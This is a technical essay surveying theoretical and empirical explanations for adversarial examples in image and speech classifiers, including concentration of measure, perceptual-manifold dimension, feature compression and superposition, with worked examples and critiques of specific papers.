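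On a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a 32-by-32 picture, at most 1 point in 7 million is farther than 0.1 from any given half of the sphere. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, 45% of the surface is farther than 0.1 from a given hemisphere. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the typical size of each is about 1/√3072, or 0.018, so for any choice of equator, almost every point is close to it.

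The same bound also covers much smaller sets. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a set *E* that covers 1% of this sphere:

1. Assume that fewer than half of all points are within 0.052 of *E*.
2. The other points then cover more than half the sphere, so less than 1% of the sphere is farther than 0.052 from them.
3. But all of *E* is farther than 0.052 from them, and *E* covers 1%. The assumption is therefore false, and at least half of all points are within 0.052 of an error.
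4. Applying the bound to that half shows that at least 99% of the sphere is within another 0.052 of it, and so within 0.104 of an error.

Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so 0.104 is a small step. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of *E* or the kind of classifier. The isoperimetry assumption in the universal law of robustness describes the same property in terms of smooth functions.

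### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer et al.) tests this on a task with a very simple rule. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

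They also used gradients to search for errors, moving each point only along its own sphere so that the right answer stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

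$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case for an attacker is a cap, with all the errors packed around one pole. Even a small cap has to reach almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance an adversary has to cover.

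This limit was compared with the results of 60 trained networks of three designs, including one with 29 million parameters. All three designs came close to the limit for their error rates. On this task, then, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

The errors can have different causes. One of the designs squares the values in its hidden layer, which suits the task well. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it got most of its 500 coefficients wrong, although its estimated error rate was still below one in 10 billion. These errors came from too little data, since the network had enough capacity to represent the perfect boundary.

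Limited capacity can also cause adversarial examples, because a network can be large enough to classify almost every point correctly but too small to be right everywhere. In 2,000 dimensions, the researchers gave this design half the hidden units it needed to separate the spheres perfectly. Its estimated error rate on the outer sphere was still only about one in a billion. By the same bound, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.17.

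Even so, it isn't an example of incompressibility. As in the robust-memorization dataset with one point at the origin, the correct rule is very short: "check whether the distance from the centre is below 1.15". The small network failed only because its design needs a separate hidden unit for each direction.

### Limits that apply to any classifier

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a high-dimensional cube rather than on a sphere. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues proved similar limits for both shapes. If the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the space, points with other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point in the space is close to one of them. Points that have the right label and no other label nearby therefore take up very little volume. Most of the class's images can be safe in this sense only if they are concentrated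 in that small volume.

For Euclidean distance in the cube, some image in the class has an adversarial example within ε if the class occupies at least this share of the cube:

$$\tfrac12 e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$$

Changing all 3,072 values of a small picture by 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves it a distance of about 1.74. For that ε, the guarantee requires the class to fill at least 1/27,000 of the cube. Volume shrinks so quickly in high dimensions that a class containing every possible picture with no value at the brightest of 256 levels would fill only about 1/170,000 of the cube. That is too small for the guarantee, and real photographs of pandas fill far less.

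The guarantee is even weaker when the limit is on the largest change to any input value, as in most experiments. If each value can change by up to 8 levels out of 255, a class would have to fill 49.8% of the cube for the guarantee to apply. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly reach their bound for this norm, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen the guarantee much.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, removed the condition on how the data are distributed by counting all possible pictures equally. For any classifier, and any class that contains at most half of all possible 1,000 by 1,000 pixel colour pictures, changing about 2,800 of a picture's 3 million colour values is enough to change the label of 99% of the pictures in that class.

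Dai and Gifford also apply this to people. They imagine someone in a room who labels each picture on a screen and leaves it unlabelled if it looks like static. Most possible pictures look like static, so the labelled ones form a class of the required kind, and small changes can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. These changes can be visible. A line drawing of a parachute over static alters few pixels, yet people see the parachute. The theorem is therefore consistent with people being robust to the faint changes that fool networks. It also covers pictures that nobody would take, which greatly outnumber photographs.

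These limits apply to networks of any size and have little to do with description length. Dai and Gifford show that a few lines of code that check whether an image's total brightness is above the midpoint give a classifier as robust as their theorem allows, up to a constant factor.

### Why photographs may be an exception

People's robustness is a good reason to think that photographs don't meet the conditions of these theorems. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) makes this argument precise. An image is safe only if it lies farther from the edge of the region the classifier assigns to its class than an adversary can move it. If that region is a ball in 3,072 dimensions and the adversary can move an image by 10% of the radius, only about 1 part in 10<sup>141</sup> of the ball's volume is safe. No other shape of equal volume has a larger safe part against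 the same adversary. So if a robust classifier exists, nearly all the images of at least one class must fit into a tiny part of the space.

Pal and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small region and the regions are far enough apart. In their example on a sphere, one class is concentrated so tightly around a point that the limit of Shafahi and colleagues no longer rules anything out, and a flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. The proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier for photographs.

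High dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width gives four times as many dimensions, but the best possible classifier can then withstand changes exactly twice as large, in proportion to the size of the images. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

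Other researchers have measured how much robustness the geometry of real images rules out. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) introduced a more accurate method than the first attempt, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). The method looks for a flat cut through image space with about 5% of CIFAR-10 images on one side and as few others as possible near the cut. The best cut had 5.2% of test images on that side, and moving it by 8 brightness levels out of 255 raised this to only 6.3%.

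A classifier that was wrong only on that side of the cut would therefore have a robust accuracy of 93.7%. The standard network in a later study by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack. Geometry accounts for at most about one percentage point of that loss. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST, where the average distance from a digit to a cut containing 1% of the digits was 6.59. The average distance from a digit to an error of an ordinary trained network, which was wrong on 0.7% of digits, was 1.3.

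These comparisons use imaginary classifiers, and nobody knows whether a network could learn to place its errors that way. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels. But adversarial training has produced CIFAR-10 networks with a robust accuracy of about 71%, which would be impossible if the geometry of photographs put an error next to nearly every image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that concentration alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

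### Random networks

Another geometric result holds for any data distribution because it concerns the network's function rather than the input space. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies untrained networks with random weights.

The simplest case is a randomly weighted sum of the input values. In *d* dimensions, the list of weights points in a direction nearly perpendicular to any given picture, so most of the products cancel and the total is small. An adversary who moves the picture along the direction of the weights avoids this cancellation. A step of about 1/√*d* of the picture's length, or about 1.8% for *d* = 3,072, is enough to reverse the sign of the total.

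Bartlett and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks are nearly linear around any fixed input. Few neurons switch on or off within a small ball around the input, so the gradient hardly changes there, and a short step along it reverses the sign of the output. The result covers networks with a fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a related result for convolutional networks.

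A random network hasn't learned a task, so it has no correct rule to compress, yet small changes to its input can reverse its output. Making the layers wider doesn't remove this weakness within the range covered by Bartlett and colleagues' theorem. Extreme depth does remove it, because a random network with enough layers gives nearly the same output for every input. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

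### How much of image space a trained network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in trained networks. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For cats, this includes every picture that the network classifies as a cat with that confidence, even if no person would call it a cat.

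To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the network's confidence in the class. They clip the pixel values to the permitted range after each step and stop when the confidence passes 90%. They estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

The first is the participation ratio. If λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

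$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In high dimensions these two distances are nearly equal, so the closer their ratio is to 1, the higher the estimate.

The participation ratios were:

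| Network and input | Network's perceptual manifold | Photographs of the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures (3,072 values) | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 |

In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the perceptual manifold for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". The neighbor method estimated at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Samples from these networks' manifolds looked like noise.

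Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of *d* dimensions at a random position in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is a type of average of the ellipsoid's radii. With *D* = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid but only 2 for one with 3,060 dimensions. In their simulations, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for those that used every dimension.

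The ellipsoid's size matters as well as its dimension. A tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be about as far from a random picture as a single point is. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine the distance, and they chose radii that roughly match the estimated volume of a real network's manifold. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is far above the roughly 3 allowed by the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The model therefore explains why distances shrink, but not why adversarial examples exist within that limit.

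The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random noise was farther from those manifolds. The distance from photographs to the manifolds correlated closely with the distance from noise. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had lower values, and some samples from those classes looked like horses, dogs and deer. But another network reached 43% robust accuracy even though its manifold for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016, so a high dimension doesn't rule out considerable robustness.

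The number of samples the neighbor method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its figures for networks are only lower bounds, and they were still rising at a million samples. The participation ratio levelled off for the CIFAR-10 networks but not for the standard ImageNet one. Sampling failed for one class in each of two robust networks, and the researchers left out networks with masked gradients.

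The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the differences between networks. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. So the threshold excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's manifold, which could make it look smaller.

The starting noise is also a problem, because if the manifold is close to every noise picture, each sample is just slightly altered noise. By the formula above, a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060. For such a network, the high dimension and the short distance from noise are partly the same finding, so their occurring together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

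In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by taking random flat slices through image space, each passing through a training photograph of a class other than the target. They searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence. The higher the dimension of the region containing such images, the lower the dimension of a slice that will usually meet it. In a standard network, they found that this region had more than 3,000 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 class.

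### Do the large regions show a lack of storage?

A flat region with 3,060 dimensions in a space of 3,072 satisfies only 12 independent constraints, while a 20-dimensional region satisfies 3,052. The network may accept so many pictures because it has no room to store the other constraints, which would support the incompressibility conjecture.

However, having more constraints doesn't always mean having a much longer description. Writing down 12 linear constraints on 3,072 values takes about 37,000 numbers. A flat 20-dimensional region has 3,052 constraints, but we can describe it by listing one point and 20 directions instead, which takes about 65,000 numbers, less than twice as many. Real photographs form curved regions, which could take far more information to describe, but we can't work out how much from their low dimension.

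One of the robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied has the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture as the standard network, so the standard network's complete lack of robustness can't be due to its number of parameters. Ordinary training doesn't include noise labelled "not a cat", so little in training pushes the network to learn constraints that exclude noise. A lack of storage could still explain why the most robust networks have about 250 dimensions instead of 10 or 20.

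The results of Fort and colleagues are mixed on this point. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduced the dimension of the accepted regions, as if each network contributed its own constraints. So did training on random labels, which forces a network to memorize more. But wider networks had higher-dimensional regions, the opposite of what a shortage of storage would suggest, and so did networks trained on more data. Networks that coped better with random noise and other distortions also had higher-dimensional regions, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions in networks that resisted attacks. The two studies used different networks and estimators, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

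A better test would train networks of several sizes on the same data, penalizing confident answers on noise and errors on adversarial pictures. The confidence threshold should match each network's usual confidence on photographs. If limited storage is the cause, small networks should still give confident answers on too many pictures however long they train, and the region of inputs that get confident answers should shrink as capacity increases. If that region shrinks just as much in small networks as in large ones, the cause was the ordinary training objective, which lacks these penalties.

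Researchers could also gradually reduce the number of bits in a robust network's parameters. If its accepted regions expanded long before its ordinary accuracy fell, that would suggest that robustness takes more information than ordinary accuracy does, although another network might store the same rule in fewer bits.

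## Do networks fail because they discard too much of the input?

Some networks fail because they discard too much of the input, and a research group at the University of Iowa argues that this feature compression is the root cause of adversarial examples. The group has proved that feature compression can make a classifier much less robust than the best possible one. But the main theorems rely on assumptions about a network's outputs or gradients that trained networks need not satisfy, and a classifier can be fragile even when it uses all of its input.

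### Reading one value or all of them

Suppose each input has *d* values, which are all +1 in one class and all −1 in the other. One classifier checks only the sign of the first value. Another checks the sign of the sum of all the values. Both are always right on ordinary inputs.

To fool the first classifier, an adversary only has to move one value from +1 to 0, a change of size 1. To fool the second, the adversary has to bring the total from *d* down to 0, and the cheapest way is to move every value by 1. In Euclidean distance, that is a change of size √*d*. No classifier can do better for both classes, because the two inputs are only 2√*d* apart. For *d* = 3,072:

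| Values the classifier adds | Smallest change that fools it | Share of the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 100% |

These classifiers would score almost the same on ordinary tests. If every value also had random noise with a typical size of 0.2, the one-value classifier would misclassify about one in 3.5 million inputs, so training for ordinary accuracy would do almost nothing to make a network read more values.

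Both classifiers reduce the input to a single number, so the amount of compression doesn't explain the difference. The difference comes from the direction in which that number changes fastest. For the total, this direction is along the line between the two classes, while for the first value it is almost perpendicular to that line.

The gap also depends on how we measure the adversary's change to the input. If the adversary may shift every value by up to some limit, both classifiers fail once that limit reaches 1, so reading more values doesn't help.

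### The analogy with communication

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) starts from Claude Shannon's model of communication. A sender encodes a message as a signal, the channel adds noise, and a receiver works out which message the sender meant. In speech recognition, the message is a sentence and the signal is its sound. Unlike a designed code, speech has many valid signals for each message, because pitch, accent and mood also affect the sound.

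Xie and colleagues assumed that valid signals for different sentences are at least some minimum distance apart. An ideal receiver can then choose the sentence whose valid signal is closest to the recording, so small changes to the recording won't cause errors. They hypothesized that a real classifier first reduces the *N* numbers in the recording to a much smaller set of *M* numbers and uses only those.

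If the reduction is a random linear map from *N* numbers to *M*, it multiplies distances between signals by about √(*M*/*N*), and the change an adversary needs shrinks in proportion. A digit classifier that reduced 784 pixels to 10 scores in this way would be vulnerable to changes of about 11% of the distance between classes. Random noise does much less damage, because most of it lies in directions that the map discards. For nonlinear reductions, Xie and colleagues proved that the worst tiny change moves the reduced numbers at least √(*N*/*M*) times as far as a random change of the same size does on average, or about 9 times as far for the digit classifier.

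This gap can't be the whole explanation, because the best classifier has one too. In the example with 3,072 equal values, the total is a single number, so *M* is 1 and the gap is at least 55, yet no classifier is more robust than one that uses this total. The Iowa group later made the same general point and began comparing a network's worst case with the best classifier's worst case.

### Checking the answer against the input

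The analogy suggests a defence. A receiver can encode its answer again and see whether the result resembles the signal it received. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, proposed this check for classifiers:

1. Take the label that the classifier gave.
2. Use a generative model to find the valid signal with that label that is closest to the input.
3. Raise an alarm if the two are unusually far apart.

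The researchers tested the check on ten sentences from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A speech synthesizer read them out, a second computer recorded them, and the program DeepSpeech transcribed the recordings. After an attack, DeepSpeech transcribed every sentence as roughly "he travels the fastest who travels alone". When the researchers fed that transcript back into the same synthesizer, the new audio had almost no correlation with the recording, so the check caught all ten attacks. It also rejected some clean recordings because DeepSpeech had transcribed them incorrectly, in one case turning "winter of despair" into "winter of this care".

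Speech suits this method because a transcript determines most of the sound once the voice is fixed, but the label "panda" determines very little about the pixels of a photograph. For handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues therefore included part of the image in the check as well. For each digit, they trained a network to predict the central 5% of pixels from the other 95%. The network for zero had an average squared error of 0.05 on real zeros and between 0.22 and 0.41 on attacked images of other digits that the classifier had labeled as zeros.

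The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. An adversary who knew about the check could try to fool it too. *One Bit Matters* noted in 2018 that attackers had bypassed every defence and detection method up to then.

Yi and colleagues prove that the check catches every attack below a certain size, but their proof assumes that the generative model works well for the whole class. Someone with such a model for every class could classify inputs robustly without the original classifier, by finding the closest valid signal for each label and choosing the best match. If that rule is too long to store, as the incompressibility conjecture supposes, then so is a set of models this good.

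### The matrix argument

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, states the hypothesis as a theorem. In the simplest version, each of *d* random points in *d* dimensions is its own class, and the points' coordinates follow a standard normal distribution.

With high probability, every pair of points is about √(2*d*) apart. A classifier that chooses the nearest point can therefore withstand any change smaller than about half that distance, which is 39 for *d* = 3,072. Gao and colleagues compare this with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and exactly 0 for every other class. Its weakness follows in four steps:

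1. The output for one class must be 0 at the points of all *d* − 1 other classes.
2. A linear output can do this only by ignoring every direction that those points span, which leaves a single direction.
3. The class's own point has a length of about 55, but its component in the remaining direction is usually less than 1.
4. An adversary can remove that component and add another small one that raises a different class's output to 1. The whole change has a typical size of about 2, whatever the dimension.

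The proof calculates these components with a QR decomposition, which takes the points one at a time and records how much of each lies outside the span of the earlier ones. The nearest-point classifier's tolerance grows with √*d* while the network's stays constant, so the network's robustness can be only about 1/√*d* of the best possible.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the requirement that the network's outputs be exactly right. The nearest-point classifier is also a linear network. Its score for each class is the dot product of the input with the class's point, minus half the point's squared length. After rescaling, its outputs for *d* = 3,072 are typically within about 0.02 of 1 or 0. A network can therefore have nearly right outputs and almost the best possible robustness, and the theorem's fragility comes from removing the last small errors. Gao and colleagues justify requiring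 exact outputs partly by convenience and partly by the match with their experiments, but an accurate classifier only needs the right output to be the largest.

A second theorem covers 2<sup>*d*</sup> inputs of the form *Az*, where *A* is a random matrix and *z* is a list of *d* signs, the last of which is the label. The classes are again separated by a distance that grows with √*d*, but a linear network that exactly outputs the last sign fails under a change of constant size. The inputs are typically about *d* long, so an adversary needs to alter an input by only about 1/*d* of its length.

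In this task, though, the nearest-point rule is no longer easy to run. With *d* = 100, it has to find the closest of about 10<sup>30</sup> points, and no fast method is known for such problems in general. The theorem therefore compares a linear network with a classifier that may be impossible to run. Part of the gap could come from the difficulty of the computation, as in the tasks built from ciphers and codes.

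For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues look at the gradients of two class scores near a given input. An adversary can imitate a move from one class to the other by making only the part of it that lies along the two gradients. If the gradients and the move point in independent random directions, this part is about √(2/*d*) of the move's length, or 2.6% for *d* = 3,072. But this assumption nearly amounts to supposing that the network has learned nothing about how the classes differ. For a trained network, one would have to measure how well the gradients line up with that difference.

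### Do trained networks fit the theory?

Gao and colleagues first trained linear networks on the second task with *d* = 12. Of 50 runs, 20 ended with perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of those the weights pointed in nearly the direction that the theorem predicts. In these 18 networks, the change needed to alter the answer averaged 36% of what the best classifier could withstand, compared with a prediction of 33%. Another network with perfect training accuracy ended up with different weights. Its measured figure was 78%, compared with a prediction of 7%, so training can reach solutions that the theorem excludes.

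Small nonlinear networks gave similar results. With *d* = 17, the predicted and measured shares were both about 15%. But the tests on artificial data used at most 17 dimensions, so they provide little evidence about how robustness changes in the thousands of dimensions of a photograph.

For handwritten digits, the researchers erased part of each of five images of a 7 until the network read it as a 1. They took half the distance between the original and the altered image as the change needed to fool a person. The attacks on the network needed between 25% and 82% of that change, and more than half of it in four of the five cases. For 784 pixels, 1/√*d* is 3.6%. The attack may have missed smaller changes that would also have worked, but on this evidence the network was far from the theorem's worst case.

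The ImageNet test used four photographs of English springer spaniels and, for each, the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. Changes of about 6% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs were enough to turn a spaniel into a hound for the network. The predictions were 7.7%, 3.5%, 3.9% and 8.1%, so they had the right size but were off by a factor of about two in the worst case. (Two of the measured percentages in the paper don't follow from the distances printed beside them. Recalculating them gives 5.9% and 7.2%.)

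This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Gao and colleagues calculate their prediction by adding up how much the difference between the two class scores changes along the straight path from one photograph to the other, then dividing by the size of the gradient at the start. In any network that is close to linear near the starting photograph, the result is roughly how far an adversary would have to move the input, whatever made the network fragile.

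They also measured the cosine between the gradient and the path, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the photographs themselves, its absolute value was between 0.0004 and 0.0022. The network's usual input has about 268,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.002. So the network is almost insensitive to the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures.

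A good dog classifier might also ignore most of the difference between a photograph of a spaniel and one of a hound, because most of it lies in the background, the lighting and the dog's position, which have nothing to do with breed. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that the network discarded useful information. Half the distance between the photographs probably also overstates how large a perturbation the best classifier could withstand, since an artist could turn the spaniel into a hound without changing the background.

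### Is compression the root cause?

Co-author Ziqing Lu said in a University of Iowa (2026) statement that trained networks are "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features". The same nine researchers chose a more cautious title for a two-page abstract, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

For a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between two points, the cosine equals the classifier's robustness divided by the best possible robustness. A low cosine is therefore the same fact as poor robustness, not a cause of it. To find a cause, we would have to explain why training produced that direction. In the example with equal values, the likely cause is that using only one value already gives nearly perfect accuracy.

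Gao and colleagues also argue that compression is necessary for fragility, as long as the gradient's size doesn't vary much. They assume the adversary must change the network's output by as much as a full move to the other class would. This assumption fails when the decision boundary is misplaced. For example, a classifier could add all 3,072 values but output "+1" only when the total is above 98% of its maximum. It uses every value, and its gradient points in exactly the right direction. Yet a change of size 1.1 is enough to fool it on one of the two classes, which makes it almost as fragile there as the classifier that reads a single value.

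Reading more of the input can make a classifier less robust. In Nakkiran's task, for example, each coordinate is right 51% of the time, and adding up more coordinates makes the classifier less robust. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) use compression as a defence in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They reduce each image to a smaller set of features before classifying it, and find that features that each draw on only a few pixels give a better defence than standard features.

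All classifiers have to discard information, since they reduce thousands of pixels to one label. Changes to a discarded value can't affect the classifier's answer. Discarding information is harmful when it makes the answer depend so heavily on the remaining values that a small change to them outweighs all the evidence the classifier ignored.

Discarding relevant information can also cause the opposite mistake. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of notes on research by Jacobsen and colleagues, describes images that differ in meaning from an original but give exactly the same output scores. Jacobsen and colleagues found them in reversible networks, whose inner layers preserve the whole input, including the differences that didn't affect the final scores.

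### When redundancy protects and when it harms

*One Bit Matters* seems to argue, contrary to the Iowa group, that networks are vulnerable because they keep too much of the input. Its simplest example is a small network that checks whether two bits are equal and also receives a third, irrelevant bit. The researchers tried nine ways of connecting the third bit. The network classified all eight possible inputs correctly only when it ignored that bit completely. In the other cases, it misclassified four or six inputs.

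The paper then defines redundancy as the information in a network's features beyond the minimum needed to predict the label as accurately as possible. It presents a proof that when the features contain everything relevant to the label, adversarial examples can exist only if those features are redundant.

The classifier that reads one of 3,072 equal values is a counterexample. On ordinary inputs, the sign of that value carries one bit, the minimum needed to give the label, so there is no redundancy. An adversary can still flip the sign. The proof includes adversarial inputs in the data distribution, but that doesn't help here because if we include attacked inputs with their correct labels, that one value no longer contains all the information relevant to the label, and the theorem doesn't apply.

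The experiments support a looser version of the idea. Networks made more robust by adversarial training had less information in their last-layer features. The paper also suggests detecting attacks by the complexity they add, but in its own measurements, one strong attack raised the average compressed size of a CIFAR-10 image only from 741.36 to 741.56 bytes.

Much of the disagreement with the Iowa group comes from the word "redundancy", which can mean two things. One is irrelevant input, such as the third bit, which a classifier does better to ignore. The other is repeated evidence, such as 3,071 further copies of the answer. Communication engineers add this kind on purpose so that a receiver can correct errors.

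The two accounts do conflict over repeated evidence. *One Bit Matters* recommends compressing inputs as far as possible with little loss of accuracy, and predicts that this will give the least vulnerable network. In the example with equal values, deleting all but one of them would not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it would produce the most fragile classifier in the table. The Iowa group is right about this case. The advice to compress is better suited to information that really is irrelevant, but accuracy on ordinary inputs can't be used to distinguish irrelevant information from repeated information.

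### Would a longer rule help?

In the example with equal values, the robust rule, "add everything", is as short as "read the first value". A network that fails on this example has enough capacity for the robust rule, so the incompressibility conjecture can't explain its failure.

The same is true of the theorem with *d* points, where robustness requires different weights but hardly any extra storage. For *d* = 3,072, the fragile network has about 9.4 million weights, and the nearest-point classifier has the same number plus one constant per class.

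The two ideas are more closely related in the task with 2<sup>*d*</sup> inputs. The fragile rule needs only one direction, which takes 3,072 numbers to write down. The nearest-point rule needs the whole matrix *A*, whose 9.4 million entries are random and so can't be compressed. A network with room for only a few thousand numbers could be accurate on ordinary inputs, but it couldn't store this robust rule and would have to rely on a compressed feature. This link is an interpretation, and a shorter robust rule may exist for the task.

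Barsbey and colleagues studied compression of the network itself in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Some networks are easy to compress because a few neurons, or a few directions in their weight matrices, account for most of their computation. Barsbey and colleagues found that this structure tends to make networks vulnerable, even after adversarial training, and contributes to universal adversarial examples, in which a single change fools the network on many different inputs. This is probably because an adversary can push along the few directions that most affect the output.

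This fits the conjecture's prediction that robust networks have longer descriptions, but a robust classifier can also have a short one. The classifier that adds all 3,072 values repeats one weight 3,072 times, so it is extremely easy to compress, yet no classifier is more robust on that task.

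## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause adversarial examples?

Packing many features into few dimensions does cause adversarial examples in small networks built to study the effect. When such a network has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, small changes to its input can fool it, and these attacks stop working once every feature has its own dimension. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. In one experiment, nearly eliminating the overlap in a classifier's final layer left the classifier about as easy to fool as before.

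A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as fur in a photograph or French in a text. Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so that more fur moves the activations further along the "fur" direction. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

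### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, the layer's activations are *a*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub>. The network reads the first feature by taking the dot product with *v*<sub>1</sub>, which gives

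$$a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3$$

The last two terms are interference. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the network recovers all three features exactly.

Now suppose an adversary adds 0.2 to each of the second and third features. The reading of the first feature falls from 1 to 0.8, although the first feature hasn't changed. The readings of the other two are still negative, so they stay at 0 after the ReLU.

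This arrangement works well on ordinary data if the features are sparse, that is, usually absent. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more of the three appear together in only about 1 input in 3,400. Giving two features a neuron each and dropping the third would instead cause an error in 1 input in 100. If each feature appears in half of all inputs, superposition loses its advantage because both arrangements cause errors in half of them. Sparsity doesn't protect against attacks, because an adversary can choose combinations of features that almost never occur in ordinary data.

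The effect grows as a layer packs in more features. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and their directions are evenly spread. The squared dot products of one direction with all 100 (including itself) then add up to 100/20 = 5. An adversary who changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with a target feature can move the target's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same Euclidean size could without superposition. The squared error can be 5 times as large, as long as the ReLU doesn't cut off the reading.

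### The first experiments

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it. Without a ReLU, training such a network on equally important features roughly amounts to minimizing

$$\sum_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\left(W_i\cdot W_j\right)^2$$

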